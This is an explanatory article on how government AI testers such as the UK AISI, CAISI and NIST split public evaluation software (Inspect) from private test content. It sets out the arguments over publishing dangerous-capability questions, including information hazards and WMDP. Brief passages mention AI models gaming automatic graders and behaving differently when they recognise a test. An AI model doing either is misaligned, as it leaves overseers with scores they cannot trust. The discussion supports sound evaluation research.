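# Open evaluation software and private test content in government AI testing

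## What an evaluation harness is, and what governments publish and withhold

An evaluation harness is the software that gives an AI model its tasks, runs its tools, scores its answers and records what happened. The harness loads test content, which consists of questions, reference answers, grading rubrics, target systems and hidden solutions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best known government body testing advanced AI models, has made its harness freely available since 2024 but keeps much of its test content private. AISI is part of the UK's science and technology department and was called the AI Safety Institute from its start in November 2023 until February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has adopted some of AISI's published software and also scores models on tests it does not publish.

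The content that AISI withholds comes mostly from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as aiding a cyber-attack or weapons development. Publishing such a test raises two concerns. The text might help somebody do harm, which makes it an information hazard (a risk of harm from spreading true information). Developers might also train their models on the test, deliberately or accidentally, which would make its results unreliable. A detailed question about making a nerve agent raises both concerns, while a question about which gloves to wear in a laboratory raises only the second.

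### One question, from file to score

AISI's *Datasets*, a page of the documentation for its harness, Inspect, gives a harmless example of a test question: "What cookie attributes should I use for strong security?" The reference answer is "secure samesite and httponly". The question and answer are stored as one row of a table with two columns, input and target. Inspect reads the row into an object called a Sample and assigns an ID number if the row has none. It sends the input to the model and keeps the target for the scorer. The target may be an exact answer or a paragraph of guidance for a human or automated grader.

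In Inspect, a component called a solver then turns the input into a finished answer. According to AISI's introductory page, *Inspect*, the simplest solver calls the model with the prompt and collects the output. Testers can chain several solvers, so that one adds standing instructions, another prompts for step-by-step reasoning and a third has the model criticise its own draft. These choices affect the score, since a model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with a better one.

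Many tasks, unlike the cookie question, require the model to use tools. If the model's reply contains a request to run a command, the harness runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and returns the output to the model as the next message. This repeats until the model submits an answer or hits a limit. AISI's first technical blog post, in May 2024, described agent tests with limits of 300,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for short tasks and 10 million for long ones. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* gives security as the main reason for this design.

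The scorer then grades the model's answers. Where the right answer is a fixed string, a text comparison is enough. For open-ended answers, AISI uses a second language model as the grader, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. The grader receives the question, the expert-written guidance and the answer, and is instructed not to use outside information. It returns one of four letters, for correct, partially correct, incorrect, or no answer because the model refused. AISI typically collects five answers to each question and averages the grades. To check the automatic grader on a new model, AISI usually has human experts grade 50 of that model's answers to each question set.

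In the May 2024 tests, the grader passed as correct fewer than 1% of the answers that human experts had marked incorrect. It was less reliable on partial credit. Its agreement with humans, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between two humans. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Finally, Inspect writes a log that includes a transcript of the model's messages, actions and tool outputs. A full transcript of a private test contains the private question, so publishing the transcript also publishes the question.

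A test produces a score, and validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from that score. If a model answers 60% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, the score measures its performance on those questions. Concluding that the model could help a novice in a real laboratory requires a further inference, which can be wrong for several reasons. The questions, answers or close variants may have been in the model's training data (training contamination), or the model may find an answer during the test, online or in files left in the test environment (search-time contamination). Its developer may have improved its performance on a known test without a matching improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure (teaching to the test). The model may also get a high score from an automatic grader without doing the intended task (grader gaming), or recognise the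 test and perhaps behave differently because of it (evaluation awareness). Keeping questions private helps against contamination and teaching to the test, but much less against grader gaming and evaluation awareness.

### Where the software stops and the content begins

With question sets the split is easy to make in code. Here is an invented example, written for Inspect, of a task that an institute could publish in full:

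```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.dataset import json_dataset
from inspect_ai.scorer import model_graded_fact
from inspect_ai.solver import generate

@task
def lab_safety(questions="s3://institute-private/lab_safety.jsonl"):
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset(questions),
        solver=generate(),
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
    )
```

The address beginning "s3" points to a file in Amazon's storage service, which normally demands a login. One line of that file might be:

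```json
{"input": "Which gloves suit work with acetone?",
 "target": "Butyl rubber. Mark nitrile as incorrect."}
```

Anyone can read the code, which shows that the test consists of open-ended questions, that the model gets one call and no tools, and that a language model grades the answers instead of a text comparison. The code doesn't include the questions or answers. They are in a separate file, and the program stops if it tries to open that file without the login. Outsiders can still run the same procedure on their own questions by entering the address of a different file, and the institute can replace every question without changing the code.

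An institute can also withhold the task file. Inspect is a library, and a tester writes a separate task file on top of it, like the short one above, containing the prompts, tool settings and limits. Somebody who has all of Inspect therefore still does not know how AISI set it up for a particular test. Test content also tends to end up in the software side, because graders work better when their instructions include worked examples, and the natural examples are real questions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen printed AISI's grading prompt almost in full, with the two worked examples redacted.

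Agent tests are harder to divide. Many of them are capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a secret string, the flag. In Inspect such a task might look like this (again invented):

```python
Sample(
    input="Find the flag on the machine named victim.",
    target="flag{9f2c}",
    sandbox=("docker", "compose.yaml"),
    files={"victim:/shared/flag.txt": "flag.txt"},
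)
```

The question is now a single generic sentence that could safely be made public. The valuable part is in compose.yaml, the file that specifies how the harness builds the practice machines, because those machines contain the weakness that the agent must find. Anyone who has the file has a good part of the solution. AISI also publishes a package for building such tests, and *Inspect Cyber*, the post announcing it, calls the environments "the core component" of an evaluation. Each test in that package consists of two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for the infrastructure it needs. Both files are test content, although they look like software.

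The problem grows with the size of the target. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, and AISI has one named The Last Ones, which imitates an attack on a company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as a chain of 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, running from reconnaissance through stolen credentials and movement between machines to the theft of data from a protected database. The agent earns credit for each milestone it reaches. The target, solution and scoring are built together, and the scoring code has to test whether the agent has reached each milestone, so the code roughly reveals the route.

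Governments can still separate public evaluation software from private test content. AISI's *Dataset Processing* documents a public function that builds an agent test from whatever folder it finds, and that folder can stay private. But the private content, once a table of text, is now a working computer network with its own versions and bugs.

### What AISI said in 2024, and what it then released

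AISI first set out its policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024). It said that it kept the details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed", and that it would publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". These restrictions serve different purposes. Keeping methods confidential helps keep the scores reliable. AISI did not say who might manipulate them, but the obvious candidate is a developer who knows how a model will be tested and prepares it accordingly. Restricting results protects company secrets and national security, and would make sense even if no developer ever cheated. Neither statement addresses whether the questions themselves are dangerous. AISI followed this policy in the same document, reporting that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology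 questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years without publishing the questions.

AISI later gave misuse publicly as a second reason for secrecy. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute wrote that it does not disclose the details of high-risk evaluation tasks, in order "to prevent misuse". Its earlier reason, given nearly two years before, concerned measurement and applied to different material.

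Inspect came out a few weeks after the February statement. AISI's list of blog posts dates the announcement to 21 April 2024, while later AISI posts put the release in May. The release history of *inspect-ai* on piwheels shows two uploads on 3 April that the developers withdrew, then a usable version that programmers could install from 21 April, and five more versions by 7 May. The UK government formally launched Inspect on 10 May with a press release, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024).

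At the launch, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, gave cooperation as the reason for releasing Inspect. He said that joint work on testing needs "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations" and hoped that other institutes, research groups and universities would build on the software. Michelle Donelan, then the responsible minister, said she had approved the release. Neither mentioned the test questions. Ten days later AISI published results for five models, which it had tested by using Inspect to run over 600 private questions and a handful of private cyber tasks. AISI has continued to run private tests on public software.

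The Inspect package originally included some ready-made evaluations. The developers moved these into a separate package in version 0.3.37, dated 2 October 2024, according to the changelog kept by Safety CLI. AISI announced that package, Inspect Evals, on 13 November as a collection of community-written versions of existing benchmarks. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire named Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute as partners and described dozens of tests in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and cybersecurity, including Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. Much hacking material was already public and AISI made it easier to run, so the line between what AISI publishes and what it withholds does not separate harmless subjects from dangerous ones.

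That same autumn AISI offered a bounty for new agent tests, and its rules for contributed tests of autonomous systems are the most explicit example of the policy. In *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, Black, Arbeid and colleagues ask contributors to write the test in Inspect, work in a private copy of a public template, and include a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the test files out of training data and lets others detect a leak. The standard is public, but AISI keeps accepted tests in a private repository.

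It is less clear than the February 2024 statement suggests how much of its method AISI still withholds. Within the year, AISI had published its grading prompt, its three tiers of testing and its practice of writing up experiments before running them, but it still withheld more than the test questions. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, AISI said it hoped to earn companies' trust in its results "without revealing our full testing methodology". It also asked for guarantees that companies would not log its test sessions.

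AISI released its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, with three plugins for different degrees of isolation, and helped CAISI and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, to adopt it. On 18 June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook that covers the other infrastructure a testing organisation needs, in five layers: running evaluations, isolating them, connecting to the companies that supply models, giving researchers a place to work, and hosting very large models. AISI said it was opening "parts of" its research stack, with links to code where open code exists. It also reported that Apollo Research had dropped its own internal framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a new version on 31 October.

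| Material | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect framework | Public | Installable since 21 April 2024 (piwheels) |
| Sandboxing plugins (Docker Compose, Kubernetes, Proxmox) | Public | AISI, August 2025 |
| Inspect Cyber | Public | Package for building cyber tests, with examples (AISI) |
| Inspect Evals | Public | Over 200 evaluations, covering open benchmarks (AISI, June 2026) |
| Engineering Playbook | Public guide; code only in part | AISI, June 2026 |
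| Prompt for the automatic grader | Public, minus two worked examples | Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen |
| Expert-written chemistry and biology questions | Private | Over 600 in May 2024 (AISI); two sets of over 280 each in December 2025 (AISI) |
| Harmful requests for testing safeguards | One public set, one private | AISI, May 2024 |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 95 public, 10 private | AISI, May 2024 |
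| Cyber ranges | Custom-built, in internal use; outlines published | AISI; *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* |
| Contributed tests of autonomous systems | Private, written to a public standard | Black and colleagues |

The evidence that test content is private is stronger for some rows than for others. AISI describes its chemistry and biology questions as private, along with ten capture-the-flag tasks that it wrote partly to check whether leaked solutions had inflated scores on the 95 public ones. Those ten served as a held-out set, meaning test items kept from model developers and the public so that scores on them can be compared with scores on exposed items. The evidence for the ranges is more indirect, because AISI says that it builds them and uses them internally but not that it will never release one. The ranges have become more important to its work. *Cyber Range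 Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the institute's move from adapting public capture-the-flag tasks to building its own networks, because the public tasks were too simple and unrealistic and rarely included defenders watching for intruders. AISI had nothing to keep secret in the public tasks, which came from other people's competitions, but it has more to withhold as it builds more of its own targets.

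### Other government bodies

CAISI also withholds tests, including PortBench and an internal version of CVE-Bench. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. In July 2026, another part of NIST started the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a much broader scheme that uses hidden data. Organisations submit unpublished datasets, each with a task to perform on it, and developers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and publishes a leaderboard showing each model's name, its scores and a measure of uncertainty.

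NIST's reasons for keeping AITE test data private have little to do with danger. The *AITE Overview* lists the first three tasks as controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), curating variants in the human genome and recognising events in public-safety video. NIST (2026) gives two reasons for using non-public data: it removes the chance that a model has trained on the test, and it lets NIST use data whose public distribution is "undesired". A hospital or a police force might have such data even if none of it would be useful to an attacker. The task specifications are public, so here too outsiders can read the procedure but not the test items.

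AITE is still small. It opened with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. It also warns readers not to expect a model's performance on these few datasets to carry over to new ones. Hidden data can keep a test uncontaminated, but scores on three narrow tasks are still limited evidence of how a model will perform on others.

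## Three positions on how much of a test to publish

AISI's split between public software and private content has critics on both sides. Some researchers want testers to publish the questions and answers too, as scientists are expected to publish their data. Others think testers should withhold more than the questions, because the methods and results of a dangerous-capability evaluation can be just as sensitive. The positions overlap in practice, since AISI defends the split for most of its work and wider secrecy for some of it, and the published arguments for full openness mostly concern ordinary benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models.

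### Publish the software, keep the content private

The first argument for sharing software is that a score can change a lot when somebody else runs the same test. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) put the same school science questions to several small models using two common styles of prompt. One listed lettered options. The other showed only the question, and the software checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. Switching from the second style to the first raised Mistral-7B's score from 50% to 72% and lowered Falcon-7B's from 40% to 26%, about what it would get by guessing. Two institutes that each wrote their own software could therefore report very different scores for the same model on the same questions without either making a mistake.

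Testers have many such details to get right. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaging over all questions gives a score several percentage points different from averaging over the 57 subjects. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used open harness, found that no test was trivial to implement and that they often had to ask a test's writers to confirm the intended method. A shared harness lets testers settle these matters once. This argument is about tools, so it appeals equally to people who want the questions published.

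Governments also have a diplomatic reason to release evaluation software openly. When AISI released Inspect, Ian Hogarth called open source a way to coordinate across borders and institutions, in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). A government can share free software without first negotiating a treaty or a contract. Hogarth also said in the UK government press release on Inspect that open AI projects such as OLMo and Pythia had inspired the decision to make it open source. Those projects publish their training data as well as their code, but AISI followed their example only on the code.

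The argument for keeping test content private starts from the risks of training contamination and teaching to the test. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that builds benchmarks, released every prompt in an early version of its safety benchmark, which tests whether chatbots give harmful answers. But Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) that both risks would probably keep later versions from being fully open. They cited AISI's policy of keeping its methods confidential as an example of a precaution against deliberate tuning.

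They also thought that secrecy could improve developers' behaviour. If a developer knows how the benchmark defines a hazard, such as encouraging violent crime, but not which prompts it uses, the developer can't prepare for particular prompts and has to make the model safer across the whole category.

Openness weakened the MLCommons test before any developer had trained on it. To share the prompts safely, Vidgen and colleagues left out specialised terms related to each hazard, and accepted that this made the prompts less effective. A private test can use the vocabulary of a real chemist or hacker. But Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged that hidden tests might lose the public's trust and teach other researchers less. They considered compromises such as withholding a random part of the benchmark or certain kinds of prompt, and publishing everything after a delay of perhaps six months.

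Test designers may keep questions private even when the content isn't dangerous. *M-GATE* (2026) describes a benchmark of grammar and translation whose designers keep the live questions private. They publish the method, the results and some example questions, and plan to release a simplified harness. They describe the policy as "protecting only what must be protected and publishing everything else". It prevents independent researchers from rerunning the same questions to check a particular score, a drawback the designers call acceptable.

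The governments that test AI have since mildly endorsed both open evaluation software and private test content. Their guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The guidance recommends frameworks such as Inspect because they reduce errors in home-made code and help others replicate results. It also mentions keeping questions, answers or both private as an optional way to reduce contamination.

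### Publish the tests as well

People who want the questions published argue from replication, the scientific practice of repeating work to see whether the result holds. *MEQA* (2025), a framework for judging question-and-answer benchmarks, states that "code, prompts and datasets should be readily available". It gives a low score to a benchmark with inaccessible data, although it accepts a description good enough for others to recreate the data. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) asks the creators of programming tests to publish all related materials after removing sensitive details such as passwords and private email addresses. It also found that only 47.4% of the benchmarks it surveyed came with reusable prompts, and only 16.7% with public logs of results.

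Public software does not meet this demand. Running Inspect on other questions may show that the software works, but not whether AISI scored a model correctly on its own chemistry questions. The evidence for shared harnesses can also support publishing the questions. If a small change in wording can move a score by 20 points, readers have good reason to want the exact wording.

Keeping questions private can also leave mistakes in them undetected. Some of the problems in GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems, were faulty. On the original set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. After Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up the problems, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. Cruz and Aji (2026) use this case in *LLM Olympiad* to show how fragile a ranking can be. It also shows the value of publication, because outsiders could find the faults only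 by reading the problems. With a private test, only the owner and people the owner gives access can look for such faults. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to inspect a benchmark's questions by hand, where possible, before relying on it, but they cannot do that with another institute's private test without such access.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) raises a further objection, that private benchmarks "shift epistemic authority to the curator", who alone decides who gets tested, when the questions change and how to score the answers. Readers have to take the curator's word for the result. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company that both sells training data to AI developers and ranks their models has a reason to write tests on which its customers do well.

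A dispute over FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, made the worry more concrete. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the episode in calling for clearer disclosure of funding and for open code and datasets "where feasible", a qualification that leaves room for some private tests.

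A state tester doesn't sell training data, and AISI has argued that independent evaluators often have legitimacy because they lack conflicts of interest. But AISI relies on companies to let it test models before release, and outsiders have few ways to check how this affects its work. Public bodies also arguably owe the public more than private ones do. If a government institute reports that a company's model could help somebody build a weapon, the finding may damage the company or lead to new rules, and the company will want to see the questions before it accepts the result. The public has the same reason to want to see them when the finding is reassuring. In its 2024 statement, AISI said that it gave companies feedback without any warranty of accuracy and was not responsible for their decisions to release models. These disclaimers lower the formal stakes of a mistake without making mistakes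 easier to find.

Cruz and Aji have the most developed plan for combining publication with a clean test. They model it on the mathematics olympiads, where contestants know the rules in advance but see the problems only on the day. The organisers would collect problems and encrypt them, without revealing even their type. They would publish a digital fingerprint of the encrypted file so that anyone could later confirm that nobody had changed it. Developers would then commit to a fixed version of their model, and the organisers would run every model through the same harness. After scoring, they would release the problems, the scoring code and the harness.

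Cruz and Aji object to tests that stay closed because such tests make it hard to tell why a score changed or what can be learned from the change. They propose keeping the questions from developers until scoring is over and then publishing them, which means organisers need new problems for every round. They had ordinary language tasks in mind, and the plan suits dangerous material less well because a delay protects a test from contamination but doesn't make a useful nerve agent recipe any safer to publish.

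Other writers would accept less than full publication. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives top marks only to creators who supply a script that reproduces all their results. It lets them keep the data private if they worry about contamination, as long as others can still run the test in some way. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a benchmark as an asset that loses value as models improve and developers learn its contents, and regains value when experts renew it. On this account, a fixed public test loses value quickly, but an opaque private one is open to capture by the companies it measures. The remedy is to be open about procedure. Without publishing any questions, a tester could disclose who runs the test, who pays for it, what qualifications the question-writers have and how the tester checks for contamination.

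In January 2026 CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide to automated testing, NIST AI 800-2. Some responses called for more openness, but the two described here don't ask a government to publish its dangerous-capability questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports releasing transcripts. Its researchers had found from transcripts of a simulated customer-service test that wrong charges and refunds were the most common failure, which the overall scores did not reveal. Releasing transcripts of a private test would expose its questions, but the comment doesn't discuss that case. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil society groups signed, asks for publicly available tests of discrimination in areas such as housing, lending and employment.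 Other responses may have asked for dangerous-capability questions to be published, but CAISI said in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that it did not plan to publish the feedback.

### Withhold more than the questions

The case for wider secrecy predates AISI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets it out. Google DeepMind led the paper, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. By May 2024, one co-author, Jade Leung, was AISI's chief technology officer, and another, Yoshua Bengio, sat on its advisory board. The paper lists four kinds of information that could spread dangerous capabilities: test datasets, results, elicitation techniques and specially trained models.

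A result can be dangerous because people learn from it that something is possible. The paper compares this to the atomic bomb, whose most valuable secret in the 1940s, it has been said, was that one could be built. If a test showed that a model could carry out a new kind of attack, publishing the finding might encourage governments or criminals to invest in it, even if they learned nothing about the method. On this view, a tester who publishes a striking score reveals sensitive information even if they hide every question.

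Elicitation techniques, such as special prompts or extra training on a narrow task, bring out abilities that a model doesn't show by default. Testers need them because a weak prompt could make a dangerous model look harmless, but a criminal with access to a similar model could use them to bring out the same abilities. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advise caution about sharing techniques, especially ones that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. They worry more about models that researchers deliberately train to be dangerous in order to study them. They compare the most original work of this kind to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a virus new abilities, and suggest that it may need very high security.

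This reasoning challenges the idea that software is the part of a test that is safe to publish. Much elicitation is done with code that gives a model tools, manages its memory and helps it recover from errors. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that its internal agents ranked among the top three teams on GAIA, a public test of general AI assistants. Code that makes a model perform unusually well in an evaluation might do the same for an attacker. Someone who accepts this argument could still publish a general framework like Inspect, but would hold back the best agents built on it.

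Models' responses to a test can also be more harmful than the questions. MLCommons published its prompts in 2024 but withheld the responses because they might, for example, name websites used by criminal hackers. Vidgen and colleagues added that skilled attackers could study unsafe responses to find ways around a model's safety filters.

Competition between developers is another reason to withhold results. If a company learns before a rival's launch that the rival's model is far ahead, it may rush its own release and cut back on safety work. A score alone could have this effect, even if the test contains nothing hazardous. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers could tell one another only that a model has passed a high threshold of danger, and share the details once the model is on the market.

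AISI accepts much of this. In October 2024 it said that evaluators hold sensitive information about how to misuse models, draw out harmful abilities and remove safeguards, and that their work could produce systems riskier than the ones they were given. Its staff see such material only if they need it. Each group with access has a list of named members, and AISI uses code names for the main companies and for each test of an unreleased model.

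AISI also has a reason for secrecy that a university or company would rarely have. To decide what to test, it works out how somebody might use a model to cause harm, which it says often requires highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. A test based on such information could reveal what the government knows. AISI regards being able to use this information as a particular strength of state testers, and in 2024 it was still working out how to share findings that touched on national security, even with the model's developer. This is close to an argument for classified testing, but AISI does not say that tests should be classified.

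Shevlane and colleagues recommend that developers report worrying results to other developers, outside experts or regulators, share their risk assessments before releasing a model, publish scientific findings and demonstrate dangerous abilities to policymakers. For each kind of information, they want the tester to weigh the harm it might do against its value to the people who would receive it.

### The questions in dispute

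Some of this disagreement is about values, because two people who agreed on every fact might still differ over how much risk to accept so that the public can check a government's work. But much of the disagreement depends on questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Does publishing dangerous-capability questions help people cause harm? If it helps very little, the remaining case for secrecy is about measurement, and a tester could publish old questions once it had finished with them. If some questions give real help, those have to stay private for good, and the worry about results and elicitation techniques deserves more weight too.

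2. How much do published tests inflate scores? Supporters of private content believe that exposure quickly ruins a test. A small or easily corrected effect would make it hard to justify hiding harmless questions about translation or laboratory gloves.

3. How long does a private test stay private once testers use it? A tester often has to send the questions to a company's computers, which is why AISI has asked companies not to log its sessions. A test that leaks after a few uses has the disadvantages of secrecy and soon loses the benefits, unless the tester keeps replacing the questions.

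4. Does open software weaken the private tests that run on it? Developers can study the public code to learn how a harness presents tasks and grades answers, and so can the models themselves. The split makes sense only if this knowledge is worth little without the questions, or if the benefits of shared tools outweigh the damage.

5. Can outsiders have good reason to trust a score from a test they cannot see? Supporters of the split hope that published methods, sample questions and outside checks can do most of the work of replication. Supporters of full publication doubt it, and wider secrecy makes the problem harder, because it removes some of the methods and results that outsiders would otherwise use to judge the score.

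## Whether publishing dangerous-capability questions would help people cause harm

Researchers who withhold test questions often call them information hazards. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) lists more than thirty kinds, including film spoilers, but only a few apply to test questions.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general approach, from which a well-prepared person can work out the details. An attention hazard can arise even if the information is already public. Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do harm faces a huge number of options, most of them poor, so anything that points to the effective ones saves a long search.

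He also described enemy hazards, in which knowledge from our own research strengthens an opponent. With test questions, this risk begins before publication, because experts who write and answer hard questions about weapons create a new document that somebody might steal. For this reason, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) advised the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to build cybersecurity infrastructure alongside its biology evaluations.

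### Four routes from a test to harm

The most obvious danger is publishing the reference answers, which would be a data hazard in Bostrom's terms. Several hundred expert-written answers about weapons work, with warnings about tempting mistakes, would bring together knowledge that is now scattered across papers and specialists' memories, and experts would already have checked it.

Some researchers therefore publish questions without answers. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) released 1,111 harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber-attacks, but left out the answers to avoid spreading dangerous information. A freely downloadable language model had written the requests, so a malicious reader could have produced a similar list without the paper. Testers can also publish hashed answers, which let a program check a guess without revealing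 the answer.

Questions written by experts can give away more, because they show which steps matter. A good test concentrates on the steps that would defeat an attacker, who may not know in advance which those are. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) deleted the questions that people could easily answer without AI, since those would not reveal whether a model adds anything. This improved the test but left a list of things a novice would struggle to look up. One question about a laboratory technique gives away almost nothing, but the attention hazard grows as questions are added and put in order, because an ordered set that covers a whole project begins to look like a plan.

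A dataset can also be used to train a model. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further on a narrow subject, using questions paired with answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that filtering dangerous material out of a model's original training data doesn't rule this out, because users may put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. A few hundred questions would probably teach a model few new facts. An agent test with an automatic scorer might be more useful, because reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs tasks and a way to score the attempts. The questions would be of little use without the answers or the scoring code. Neither paper measured how much a leaked test would improve a harmful model, so this route is more speculative than the first two.

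Finally, published results can do harm without any of the test content, as Shevlane and colleagues argued by comparison with the atomic bomb. This is a clear idea hazard. A malicious reader who learns that a certain model beats experts at a sensitive task also learns which tool to try. AISI publishes many such scores anyway, which suggests that it considers the warning to policymakers and the public worth the risk.

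### A test designed to be safe to publish

In 2024 Li and colleagues, a large group of academics and consultants, tried to avoid these dangers by writing a test they could release in full. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, contains about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The group complained that existing tests of hazardous knowledge were private, which made it hard for outsiders to study how to reduce the risk. They particularly wanted to help research on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model.

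They divided knowledge into three levels. At the bottom is textbook science and at the top are instructions for making or using a weapon. Between them is specialist knowledge that a weapon-maker would need but that is much less dangerous to print. WMDP asks about this middle level, and its writers used three ways of getting close to the top level without entering it:

- **Precursors.** In biology, they asked about published research that comes before the most dangerous work.
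- **Neighbours.** In chemistry, a single topic can range from harmless to very sensitive, so they wrote questions near the boundary.
- **Components.** A cyberweapon has several parts, and a question can test whether a model understands one part without explaining how to assemble the whole.

Experts then flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed every flagged question. Most of the worries concerned biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked each question in those subjects. Lawyers reviewed the dataset against US export controls, which cover technical information as well as goods. The team also kept some areas of biology out of the benchmark.

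The filtering left Li and colleagues with 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. They used these to check whether the public questions were a good stand-in for more dangerous ones, testing two open models before and after unlearning. On the public biology questions, unlearning cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% and that of Yi-34B from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would score 25%. Each model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

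This is encouraging for the proxy approach, though it comes from only two models, both now old and weak. The results after unlearning are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the method removed a good deal of introductory virology too and would probably have lowered scores on almost any set of virology questions, dangerous or not. The withheld questions tested recall in the same way as the public ones, so the check could not show whether either set predicts what a model can help someone do.

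Li and colleagues cautioned that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score is ambiguous, because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The benchmark is therefore most informative when models score low, and their scores soon rose. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis from mid-2025, found that models were already close to the maximum score on most publicly described biology tests, including WMDP. It compared many of WMDP's questions to a science quiz.

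Ackerman and colleagues also object that a total score on unrelated questions doesn't show where a model is strong. Suppose a test has ten groups of ten questions. One model answers four questions correctly in every group, and another answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the rest. Their scores, 40 and 50, look similar, but the second model has mastered half the groups and the first has mastered none. Ackerman and colleagues wanted questions tied to the tasks that make up an attack, so that a tester could see which tasks a model helps with. Such a test should be more informative than WMDP, but the links between its questions also make it risky to publish.

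The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggested another way to avoid writing dangerous questions for models that work with proteins and genes instead of ordinary language. Public benchmarks already measure how well such models predict the effects of mutations, and a tester can run the same benchmarks on viral proteins as a safety check. The developers of one protein model, ESM3, did this to compare a version trained without certain viral data with a version trained on all the data. The filtered version did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others. The approach only works where a suitable scientific benchmark exists.

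### Biology tests with restricted access

Ackerman and colleagues, for example, published only part of their test on bacterial weapons. Ten biosecurity experts helped divide an attack into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. They marked which tasks were essential and estimated how much AI might help with each. Experts and non-experts then wrote 2,991 questions, which the researchers cut to 1,361.

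The paper gives the categories and elements because they are so general that they add nothing to the existing literature. It also includes a few sample tasks and questions. But the researchers share the full, ordered list of 117 tasks only with vetted users, reasoning that it could give an attacker a step-by-step "blueprint". They were evidently more worried about the list's completeness and order than about any individual item, which fits Bostrom's account of attention hazards.

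Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with *ABC-Bench*, a set of three molecular biology tasks for AI agents, which they ran on Inspect. They described all three tasks and published the scores, but omitted the prompt for the most sensitive task. They acknowledged that publishing even this much creates an attention hazard, but judged that the benefits of systematic testing outweighed it. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have used the benchmark to test their models.

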